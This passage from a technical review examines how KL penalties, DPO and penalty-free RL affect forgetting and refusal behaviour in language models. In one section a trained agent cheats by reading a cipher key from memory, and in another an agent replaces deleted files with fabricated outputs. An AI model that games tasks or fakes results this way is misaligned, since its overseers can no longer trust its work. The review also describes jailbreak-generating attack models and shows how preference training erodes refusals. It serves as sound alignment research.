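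A penalty towards the reference could in principle also reduce this instability, since it slows changes to the policy, but the evidence is mixed. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tested a β of 0.001, with the penalty in the reward, on a 1.5B model learning grade-school maths from very stale samples. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. Shah and colleagues had more success with a 7B model trained on competition maths with a lag of 10. Training was stable with the simple log-ratio estimate in the reward or Schulman's estimate in the loss. It was unstable when either estimate was used in the other position, and when there was no penalty. So the penalty can stabilize asynchronous training, depending on how the developer implements it. Neither experiment tested behaviour outside the training task.

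### Masking tokens by divergence

The agent recipes mostly deal with the mismatch directly, by ignoring tokens on which the training policy and the sampler disagree too much. The GLM-5 team's rule compares the two engines' probabilities for each token under the same checkpoint, and drops the token if one is more than twice the other. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a replacement for PPO's clipping. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) sets out the rule clearly. For each token of a sampled response, it works as follows:

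1. The inference engine records μ, the probability it gave the token when writing it.
2. The training engine computes π, the probability of the same token under the current policy.
3. The algorithm estimates how far apart the two distributions are. A full comparison would cover the whole vocabulary, so the cheapest version treats every other token as a single alternative. The total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, is then just |π − μ|.
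4. If this distance exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push π further from μ, the token contributes nothing to the update. Otherwise it contributes its advantage multiplied by π/μ.

Ivison and colleagues set δ to 0.1. If a token in a successful response had a probability of 1% when it was sampled and now has 5%, the ratio is 5, so clipping at DAPO's upper bound of 1.28 would stop rewarding any further increase. DPPO would still reward an increase, because the distance is only 0.04, below δ. If the token has instead gone from 50% to 62%, the ratio is 1.24 and clipping would allow a further increase, but DPPO would not, because the distance is 0.12. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens, which are often the exploratory ones, more tightly than common tokens, for which the same ratio moves much more probability. Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained more efficiently and stably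 than GRPO, and Ivison and colleagues found that it limited collapse.

### Why these limits cannot preserve refusals

Like clipping, DPPO measures distance from a policy that keeps changing. Suppose a training prompt asks for something the model should refuse, and the policy starts its reply with a refusal 95% of the time. If the reward favours attempting the task, DPPO lets the refusal probability fall to about 85% before it masks updates that would lower it further. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit is now 75%. After nine rounds the model refuses 5% of the time, even though each step stayed within the threshold.

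A KL penalty towards a fixed reference would measure the model's whole distance from that reference, however gradually the model had changed, and would not reset with each batch. If the choice is simply between refusing and attempting, that distance is 2.65 nats. The penalty could still be small, at about 0.11 of reward with DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 and less than 0.003 with a β of 0.001.

The same thing happens when the limit takes the form of a KL penalty. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes a method for asynchronous agent training whose KL term measures distance from the sampler instead of a fixed reference. For a single round, the ideal policy follows the familiar formula with the sampler in place of the reference:

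π₁(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Now let the first sampler be the starting model π₀, and let each round's ideal policy be the sampler for the next. The exponentials multiply, and after n rounds

πₙ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( n · r(x, y) / β )

This is the policy that a fixed reference would give with β divided by n. For a model that starts at 20% correct with β = 1, a fixed reference holds the ideal success rate at 40%. With the sampler as the anchor, the ideal rate is 40% after one round, 97% after five and 99.98% after ten. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy in each round, but the pull towards the starting model still fades as training goes on. This helps the model learn a task, but it also means that such a term can't protect earlier behaviour that the reward works against.

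### Where safety training comes in

If the RL loss has no term that preserves the model's earlier refusals, whether it keeps refusing depends on what the developer trains it to do before, during and after RL. The reports contain little information about this.

| Recipe | Model at the start of RL | Safety training | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after SFT on R1's responses | None in the recipe | None |
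| GLM-5 | Zhipu's own SFT model | None named in the accounts of SFT and general RL | None among the eight headline benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot's own SFT model | During RL | Red-teaming of the finished model |
| TMax | Qwen3.5-9B, already post-trained by Alibaba | None added | A small manual check for cheating |

DeepSeek made Skywork's starting models by SFT alone, with no dedicated safety stage, so any refusals came from R1's example responses or from the Qwen models they were built on. The Skywork team then trained only on maths and code, and did not test whether the refusals survived this training.

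Kimi K2 is the clearest case of safety training inside the RL stage. Moonshot used an attack model to turn prompts about violence, fraud and similar risks into jailbreak attempts, and a judge model to decide whether each response was safe. This makes refusing part of the reward, a more direct way to preserve it than a penalty on drift. But the red-teaming results compare the finished model with other companies' open models, so they don't show how RL changed Kimi K2's behaviour. The abstract of the K3 report covers coding, agentic, knowledge, reasoning and vision tasks, but no safety results.

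GLM-5's team removed the KL term from reasoning RL but used a different safeguard, a final stage of on-policy distillation, because it found that training on one objective after another can erode earlier abilities. In this stage, the model writes responses to prompts from the earlier RL stages, and each token's advantage is log(π_teacher/π), where the teacher is a checkpoint from the end of an earlier stage. Averaged over the model's own responses, this advantage is exactly minus the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher, so the final stage trains the model to reduce that divergence.

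Distillation of this kind could restore refusals, but only if the teacher still has them and the prompts trigger them. The GLM-5 team describes the objectives of general RL as correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, and does not mention harmful requests.

TMax raises the most direct concern because its reward may discourage refusals. The dataset covers nine subject areas about equally, including security, and one of its imagined users is a "red-team operator crafting an evasion payload". Such work can be legitimate, but a model that declines the task fails the check and gets no reward. A KL penalty would directly penalize drift from the reference model on these prompts. Ivison and colleagues evaluated the model on terminal tasks, software bugs and competition maths, but report no refusal rates.

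Ivison and colleagues did check the trained model's Terminal-Bench runs for cheating, and found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the key from the program's memory, noted that this was cheating, and submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, made placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. They don't report the same check for Qwen3.5-9B before RL or for a run with the KL penalty, so we don't know whether the training caused this behaviour or whether staying closer to the reference model would have reduced it.

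## DPO: staying near the reference without a penalty term

Most of the agent recipes did nothing to keep the model close to the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no penalty term either, but its loss includes the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to do what RLHF does, with no reward model and no sampling of responses during training. The paper derives DPO from the same KL-regularised objective as RLHF, but DPO protects the starting model's behaviour less well than a KL penalty does. In one experiment, researchers used DPO only to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and the models ended up refusing far less often.

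### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses to the same prompt: y⁺, which a rater preferred, and y⁻, which the rater rejected. The derivation starts from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and renormalises. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

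Every policy therefore implies a reward function, apart from a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers y⁺ depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. When the implied rewards go into this formula, the term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. This makes the method practical, since computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. What remains depends on a single number, the margin:

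m = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

The DPO loss is −log σ(βm), averaged over the pairs. Minimising it makes the observed preferences as probable as possible.

The margin measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred response, relative to the reference. At 20 nats, the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ are about 485 million times what they were under the reference. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the policy can reach this margin by raising the log-probability of the preferred response by an average of only 0.1 nats per token and lowering that of the rejected response by the same amount.

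### How the reference slows training

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the margin is zero on every pair. Each update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model affects only the weight in front, σ(−βm). With β at 0.1, this weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 nats, 0.12 at 20 and 0.007 at 50. Updates on a pair therefore shrink as the policy moves away from the reference on that pair. If each update changed the margin in proportion to the weight, reaching 50 nats would take about 18 times as many updates as reaching 20. A smaller β delays this shrinkage. With β at 0.01, the weight is still 0.38 at 50 nats.

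Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. The weighting shrinks DPO's update on a single pair but never reverses it, whereas a KL penalty reverses the update once further movement would increase the penalty more than the reward. The weighting may also shrink the update too little. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that for models trained on images and text, it often fails to suppress large, noisy gradients from rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely.

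The fixed dataset is the other restraint. In the original procedure, the reference model generates pairs of responses, people label them, and training passes over those pairs a limited number of times. The policy doesn't generate responses during training, so it can't discover and reinforce new ways to exploit the reward, as an RL policy can. But this also means that no one scores the updated policy's responses, so if probability moves to a bad response outside the dataset, the loss gives no signal to correct it.

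### When the best margin is infinite

Disagreement between raters can keep the margin finite. If 80% of them prefer y⁺, the pairs labelled the other way raise the loss as the margin grows, and the total loss is lowest where the model's predicted preference is also 80%. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best value of βm as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer y⁺. With β at 0.1, the best margin is 13.9 nats for an 80% preference and 46 nats for a 99% preference. If the preference is unanimous, the best margin is infinite for any β.

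Unanimous labels are common because datasets are small. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when a pair has only a few labels. A pair with one label is always unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that if no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response separately, every optimal policy has an infinite margin on every pair. This is true for any β, which affects only how quickly training approaches that end point.

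A reward model trained on the same labels would in theory also give infinite differences in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that in practice developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO skips this step, so it relies more on early stopping. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, IPO, replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target. One common form of the loss is (βm − 1)², where m is the margin. With β at 0.1, the target is 10 nats, and the loss pushes the margin back down if it goes higher.

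### Both responses can become less likely

Even a modest margin can let the model move far from the reference, because it fixes only the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. With a margin of 20 nats, the preferred response can have risen by 10 and the rejected one fallen by 10, or the preferred response can have fallen by 10 and the rejected one by 30. The DPO loss is 0.13 in both cases, but in the second the preferred response is 22,000 times less likely than under the reference, and the lost probability has gone to other responses.

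Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

A model scores each token by the inner product of an internal state vector and a vector for that token. When the preferred and rejected responses are one token each, DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", the first coordinate represents agreement and the second emphasis, and the vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.5, 1) for "Never". The direction is then (0.5, −1). Moving the state by that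 amount changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" rises by 1.25 relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but falls by 1 relative to "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the sums H⁺ and H⁻ of the model's internal states over the tokens of each response:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more alike. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones.

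After the chosen and rejected responses diverge, DPO pushes down the later tokens of the rejected one. This raises each alternative token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most and the others can lose probability. If the model gives 60%, 30% and 9% to three alternatives and 1% to the rejected token, a hard enough push can raise the first alternative to 75% and lower the second to 21%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets stronger as the rejected response becomes rarer. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) observed the same pattern on code, where correct and incorrect solutions both lost probability to the output that was already most likely.

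### What displacement did to refusals

Razin and colleagues started their refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in its training set, which was drawn from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had the same label, a reward model selected the preferred one.

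After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and dispreferred responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. Much of the probability moved to responses with the opposite meaning, as in the "No" and "Never" example.

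Refusal rates fell even though the reference model was in the loss throughout. They rose instead when the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, which mostly contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses also avoided the fall. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses stopped it too, but raised refusals less than filtering did. The comparison didn't include a KL penalty on the model's own responses, so it doesn't show whether one would have worked.

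Displacement doesn't always reduce refusals. *Suan* (2026) reports that DPO made models very reluctant to give harmful answers while sharply lowering the probability of the preferred responses. The models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO after SFT raised a Llama model's refusal rate from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful prompts and from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless ones. Other models moved in the opposite direction. A small Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), trained with β at 0.1, learned to rank refusals above its own harmful answers almost perfectly in training, yet refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The margin in the training log therefore doesn't reliably predict what the model will write.

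A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be useful, because pairs often contain two mediocre responses and a better policy would give neither. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, construct a case in which the best response is missing from the dataset and DPO correctly raises its probability by generalising from the two responses that are present. Some decline is also unavoidable if the reference model first went through SFT on the preferred responses. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence from reference to policy, and it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. Displacement becomes a safety problem when the model generalises in the wrong direction, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell whether that has happened.

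### Coverage and the KL that DPO leaves uncontrolled

DPO compares the policy with the reference only on responses in the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with three possible responses, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. A policy that splits evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does a policy that always gives C, which nobody has rated.

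Song and colleagues study this problem in terms of coverage. They call the reference's coverage global if, for every policy, prompt and response,

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C

for some constant C. Since a policy could put all its probability on any one response, the reference has to give every response a probability of at least 1/C. With 100,000 possible tokens and responses 50 tokens long, there are 10²⁵⁰ responses, so C can't be smaller than that. They show that DPO comes close to the best policy if C is moderate and DPO fits the rewards well on the reference's responses. Without global coverage, they prove that a policy can fit those rewards well and still be infinitely far from the reference in KL divergence. Ordinary language models give every response some probability, so the divergence won't literally be infinite, but it can be very large.

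RLHF with a KL penalty doesn't need such broad coverage. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20 nats. It grows without limit as β approaches zero, so it gives no guarantee for RL without a penalty.

To test whether an explicit penalty helps DPO, Song and colleagues built a hybrid, HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs but also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy and penalises their KL divergence from the reference. They trained two models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries:

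| Model and method | Win rate (%) | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so DPO's divergence was at least 0.8 nats per token for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. This is direct evidence that the reference model in the DPO loss does not replace a penalty on the policy's own responses. The penalty both reduced drift and improved the summaries. The experiment didn't measure refusals, though, and its KL figures are for the training task.

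Quality can also decline within a single pass over the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same kind of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate first rose and then fell, much as it does when RLHF exploits a flawed reward model. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference.

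β did have a clear effect in these experiments, with higher values leaving the policy closer to the reference. It works mainly by slowing movement during a run of limited length, in line with the theory of Fisch and colleagues. IPO usually stayed closer still and over-optimised less, especially at the largest size. A finite target doesn't solve every problem, however, because Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO. A fixed target for the margin still allows both responses to fall.

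### Iterative DPO for reasoning

DPO can also learn from automatically checked answers. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied it to Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety. For the grade-school maths dataset GSM8K, each round worked as follows:

1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
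2. A program compared the final answers with the known ones. The researchers also added a human-written solution, in case all of the model's attempts were wrong.
3. They formed up to 10 pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000.
4. They trained the model on these pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the reference.
5. The trained model became both the starting point and the reference for the next round.

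The loss in step 4 added a likelihood term for the correct solution:

−log σ(βm) − α log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

where |y⁺| is the length of the solution in tokens. They set β to 0.1 and α to 1. The extra term makes it costly for the correct solution to lose probability. Take the earlier 20-nat margin and a correct solution of 100 tokens. The plain DPO loss is 0.13 whether that solution rises by 10 nats or falls by 10, but with the likelihood term the fall costs 0.2 more. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets the term as a constraint that holds up the preferred response while DPO widens the margin.

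Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, and to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%. The correct solutions became less likely during plain DPO training but more likely with the likelihood term, so displacement probably explains at least part of the difference. Fresh samples also helped, since a second round raised accuracy more than doubling the number of pairs in the first round, which gave 74.8%.

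Replacing the reference after each round keeps training from slowing down, but it also removes the restraint built up in earlier rounds. Suppose the margin on some pair grows by 20 nats in every round. By the start of the fourth round, the policy is 60 nats from the original model on that pair. The gradient weight would be 0.002 with the original reference, but with the new reference it is 0.5 again. Penalties that keep the policy near the sampler have the same weakness.

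The likelihood term doesn't pull the model back towards the original chat model either. It keeps correct maths solutions probable, including some that the original model rarely wrote, and has no direct effect on refusals. Pang and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy on GSM8K, on harder competition maths and on science questions. These scores don't measure whether the model still refused harmful requests after four rounds.

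### DPO and penalty-free RL compared

Neither method has a separate KL penalty, but they limit drift in different ways:

| | DPO | Verifiable-reward RL with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | In the loss, measured on the training pairs | No role after the start |
| Training responses | Fixed pairs | Fresh samples from the policy |
| When updates fade | As the margin on a pair grows | When all responses to a prompt earn the same reward |
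| End of training | After a set number of passes over the pairs | When the developer stops sampling |
| Untrained prompts | No direct constraint | No direct constraint |

The reference gives DPO an advantage on pairs it has already learned, because its updates on them shrink as the policy moves away from the reference. RL with β at zero has no such adjustment for distance from the starting model, but it has the advantage of training on samples from the current policy. If an update moves probability to a new wrong answer, that answer will start to appear among the samples and the checker will reject it, although this feedback covers only what the checker scores. DPO would correct that answer only if someone collected new pairs.

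The amount of training also differs. Pang and colleagues used at most about 60,000 pairs in each round and chose when to stop by testing on held-out problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B run sampled about nine million responses. A short DPO run may drift less because it ends sooner, regardless of its loss function. A developer could also stop an RL run early, but would usually give up some of the reasoning gains.

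DPO can damage abilities that the preference data don't cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) first trained models on common-sense and maths data, then applied DPO using a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Scores on common-sense and maths tests fell significantly. An alternative method with an explicit regularisation term preserved the scores, but it also used a different preference loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regularisation term. Researchers at MIT and Princeton have measured forgetting directly in RL, including in runs without a KL penalty.

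Developers can use DPO to train refusals directly by including harmful requests in the preference data. If each pair clearly contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, the loss rewards refusing, and Razin and colleagues showed experimentally that this can work. RL on maths alone does not reward refusals.

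## The MIT and Princeton experiments on forgetting

Maths training without a KL penalty preserves refusals only if RL has little effect on them. Two groups measured how much RL changes behaviour outside its training task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) at MIT compared penalty-free RL with SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) at Princeton made a similar comparison and also ran RL with and without the penalty. Both groups found that RL causes far less forgetting than SFT, and both attribute this to on-policy sampling. They disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting, and neither published separate results for refusals.

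### The MIT comparison of RL and SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and trained separate copies on maths questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset, on chemistry questions, and on calling software tools. They ran RL using GRPO with the Dr. GRPO loss, sampling 64 responses per prompt, rewarding only success, and setting β to zero. They ran SFT on the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones.

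The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (coding). They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at a given score on the new task. Comparing one run of each method would be misleading, because a gentle SFT run forgets little but also learns little of the new task.

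As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in maths, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses on the old benchmarks. The same gap appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

None of the six language benchmarks tests refusals. A model could keep its scores on all of them and still start answering requests it used to decline. Every language-model RL run set the KL coefficient β to zero, so these runs can't show how a KL penalty would have changed the results.

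### Why on-policy training might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that among the many policies that solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the starting model in KL divergence. They call this principle RL's Razor. Their argument treats RL with a 0/1 reward as a repeated pair of steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and keep the correct ones. The kept responses follow the current policy's distribution conditioned on success. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the current policy.
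2. Move the policy towards that distribution.

SFT moves the policy towards whatever distribution produced the training responses, which may be a long way off.

The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the policy closest to the starting model among those that are always correct. As β tends to zero, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective approaches the same policy, but here RL reaches it without a penalty.

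The conditions are demanding, because the policy has to fit the filtered distribution almost exactly at each round, and the set of possible policies needs a geometric property that, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, neural networks generally lack. Ordinary RL takes small gradient steps instead, which changes the result even for a model with only three possible responses. Suppose two are correct, A at 15% and B at 5%, and the third is wrong, at 80%. Exact policy-gradient steps on the three scores raise A's share of the correct answers from 75% to 94% by the time the success rate reaches 94%, because the more common response gets more reinforcement. Yet the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.12 nats above the minimum for that success rate. On-policy training can therefore remove most of a less common behaviour while staying close to the reference in KL.

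Unlike SFT, GRPO also lowers the probability of incorrect responses. To separate this effect from that of on-policy sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with two more algorithms. One sampled from the current policy but learned only from correct responses, and it retained old skills about as well as GRPO. The other, SimPO, learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses, and it forgot about as much as SFT. On-policy sampling therefore appears to explain why GRPO forgets less than SFT.

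They also tested a rival explanation, that models forget less under RL because it changes only a small fraction of the weights. In their runs, this sparsity came from training in a low-precision number format, which rounded away many of RL's tiny updates. At higher precision, the sparsity vanished and performance was the same.

### The parity task and the oracle

RL on language models takes too much compute to run to convergence hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version. In ParityMNIST, a small network classifies images of handwritten digits and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies can achieve perfect accuracy. They pretrained the network on this task and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, then fine-tuned it on parity alone. They measured forgetting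 by the drop in accuracy on FashionMNIST. They collected about 500 results per method, including checkpoints from partway through training.

On the parity images, the RL and SFT results fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Two labelling schemes for SFT gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

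The reference model is the first argument of this KL divergence. The KL penalty uses the reverse direction, which did nearly as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93.

A good fit doesn't establish that distance from the starting model causes forgetting, so the researchers ran a control using "oracle" labels, the perfectly accurate answers closest to the pretrained network's own. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network gives 30% to 0, 20% to 4, 10% to 8 and 40% to odd digits. The oracle drops the odd digits and rescales the rest to 50%, 33% and 17%. With the policy as the first argument, the KL divergence from the starting network is 0.51 nats for the oracle and 1.20 nats for always answering 0. SFT on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In this task, forgetting depended more on which answers the network learned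 to give than on the training algorithm.

The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They may be right, but the fit leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained in runs of a single 3B model.

The toy result also depends on the network's pretraining. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a similar network on clothing alone, then used GRPO to teach it parity. Clothing accuracy fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The MIT network had been pretrained on both tasks, so it could learn parity with much smaller changes.

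### The Princeton comparison

Chen and colleagues used four instruct models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model on one of IFEval, MMLU or Countdown (using arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target), then tested it on the other two. They also tested every model on competition maths and two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. They define the drop as the average loss of accuracy over these five untrained tasks.

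Llama 3.3 70B generated the SFT responses, which were filtered for correctness. The GRPO runs below used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
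| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT learned more than GRPO on IFEval, so its larger drop there could partly reflect that larger gain. On Countdown, GRPO learned far more than SFT and still forgot almost nothing. REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm that doesn't compare responses as GRPO does, also forgot little, although it usually learned less.

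Self-SFT, a second kind of SFT, complicates the MIT account. The starting model writes the responses and the trainer keeps the correct ones. This caused a lot of forgetting, with Llama 1B losing 34.6 points on the untrained tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU. Under the MIT account, Self-SFT should have caused very little, because the kept responses are samples from the same kind of filtered distribution as the MIT oracle.

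The KL figures suggest that this happened because the Llama model had not learned the distribution its data came from. With the reference model as the first argument, its estimated divergence was 39.3 nats, while a model that went from 20% to 99% correct and changed nothing else would move about 3.2. A small network can learn a distribution over ten digits accurately, but with at most five sampled responses per question, two passes and a high learning rate, a language model can easily overfit to particular wordings. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting by having the current model write new responses at the start of each pass. Data from the starting model is therefore not enough, and the samples have to be regenerated as the policy changes.

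They use a simulation to suggest why this happens. It represents the model as a curve with two humps, a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task, and training has to move the small hump to a new position. The SFT-like objective stretches the small hump and takes probability from the large one, which loses 0.12 of its overlap with the target. The RL-like objective moves the small hump and leaves the large one mostly intact. But the result depends on the set-up. With only one hump, the RL-like objective caused slightly more forgetting than the SFT-like one (0.70 against 0.64), and even with two humps it began to cause forgetting when the new position was far enough away.

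### β at 0.05 and at zero

Chen and colleagues then repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance between gain and drop was similar to that at β = 0.05 for every combination of model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that the KL penalty does not explain why RL causes so little forgetting.

This comparison tests the penalty more directly than the evidence from the reasoning recipes because it starts from instruct models, changes only β, and measures performance on other tasks. It is good evidence that, in runs of this kind, developers usually lose little average performance by dropping the penalty.

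The exception, Llama 8B on IFEval, is also the only case in the table where GRPO forgot more than a fraction of a point even with the penalty. In the other cases there was almost no forgetting to prevent, so those runs can't show whether the penalty helps when forgetting is substantial. One group of runs is too little to establish that it does, but this is the group where one would expect to see a difference.

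The averages also hide the safety results, because Chen and colleagues don't report the safety datasets separately. If both safety scores fell by 10 points and the other three scores rose by 7, the reported drop would be −0.2, the same as for Llama 8B trained on MMLU. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

They do give separate results for AlpacaEval, a test of conversation in which a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. Llama 8B began with a win rate of 41.6%. It scored between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO, depending on the training task, and between 0% and 23.5% after SFT. RL therefore preserved its conversational ability. Researchers at Amazon and Duke tested separately whether models still refuse harmful requests after maths and code training, by measuring their harmful answers.

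### How well KL predicts forgetting

The two groups disagree most clearly about the MIT curve. Chen and colleagues estimated KL divergence, with the reference model as the first argument, for their two smaller models. Across 18 results (two models, each trained on three tasks with SFT, Self-SFT and GRPO), the correlation between KL divergence and the drop was only 0.52. Squaring that gives 0.27, which is roughly comparable with an R² and far below MIT's 0.71.

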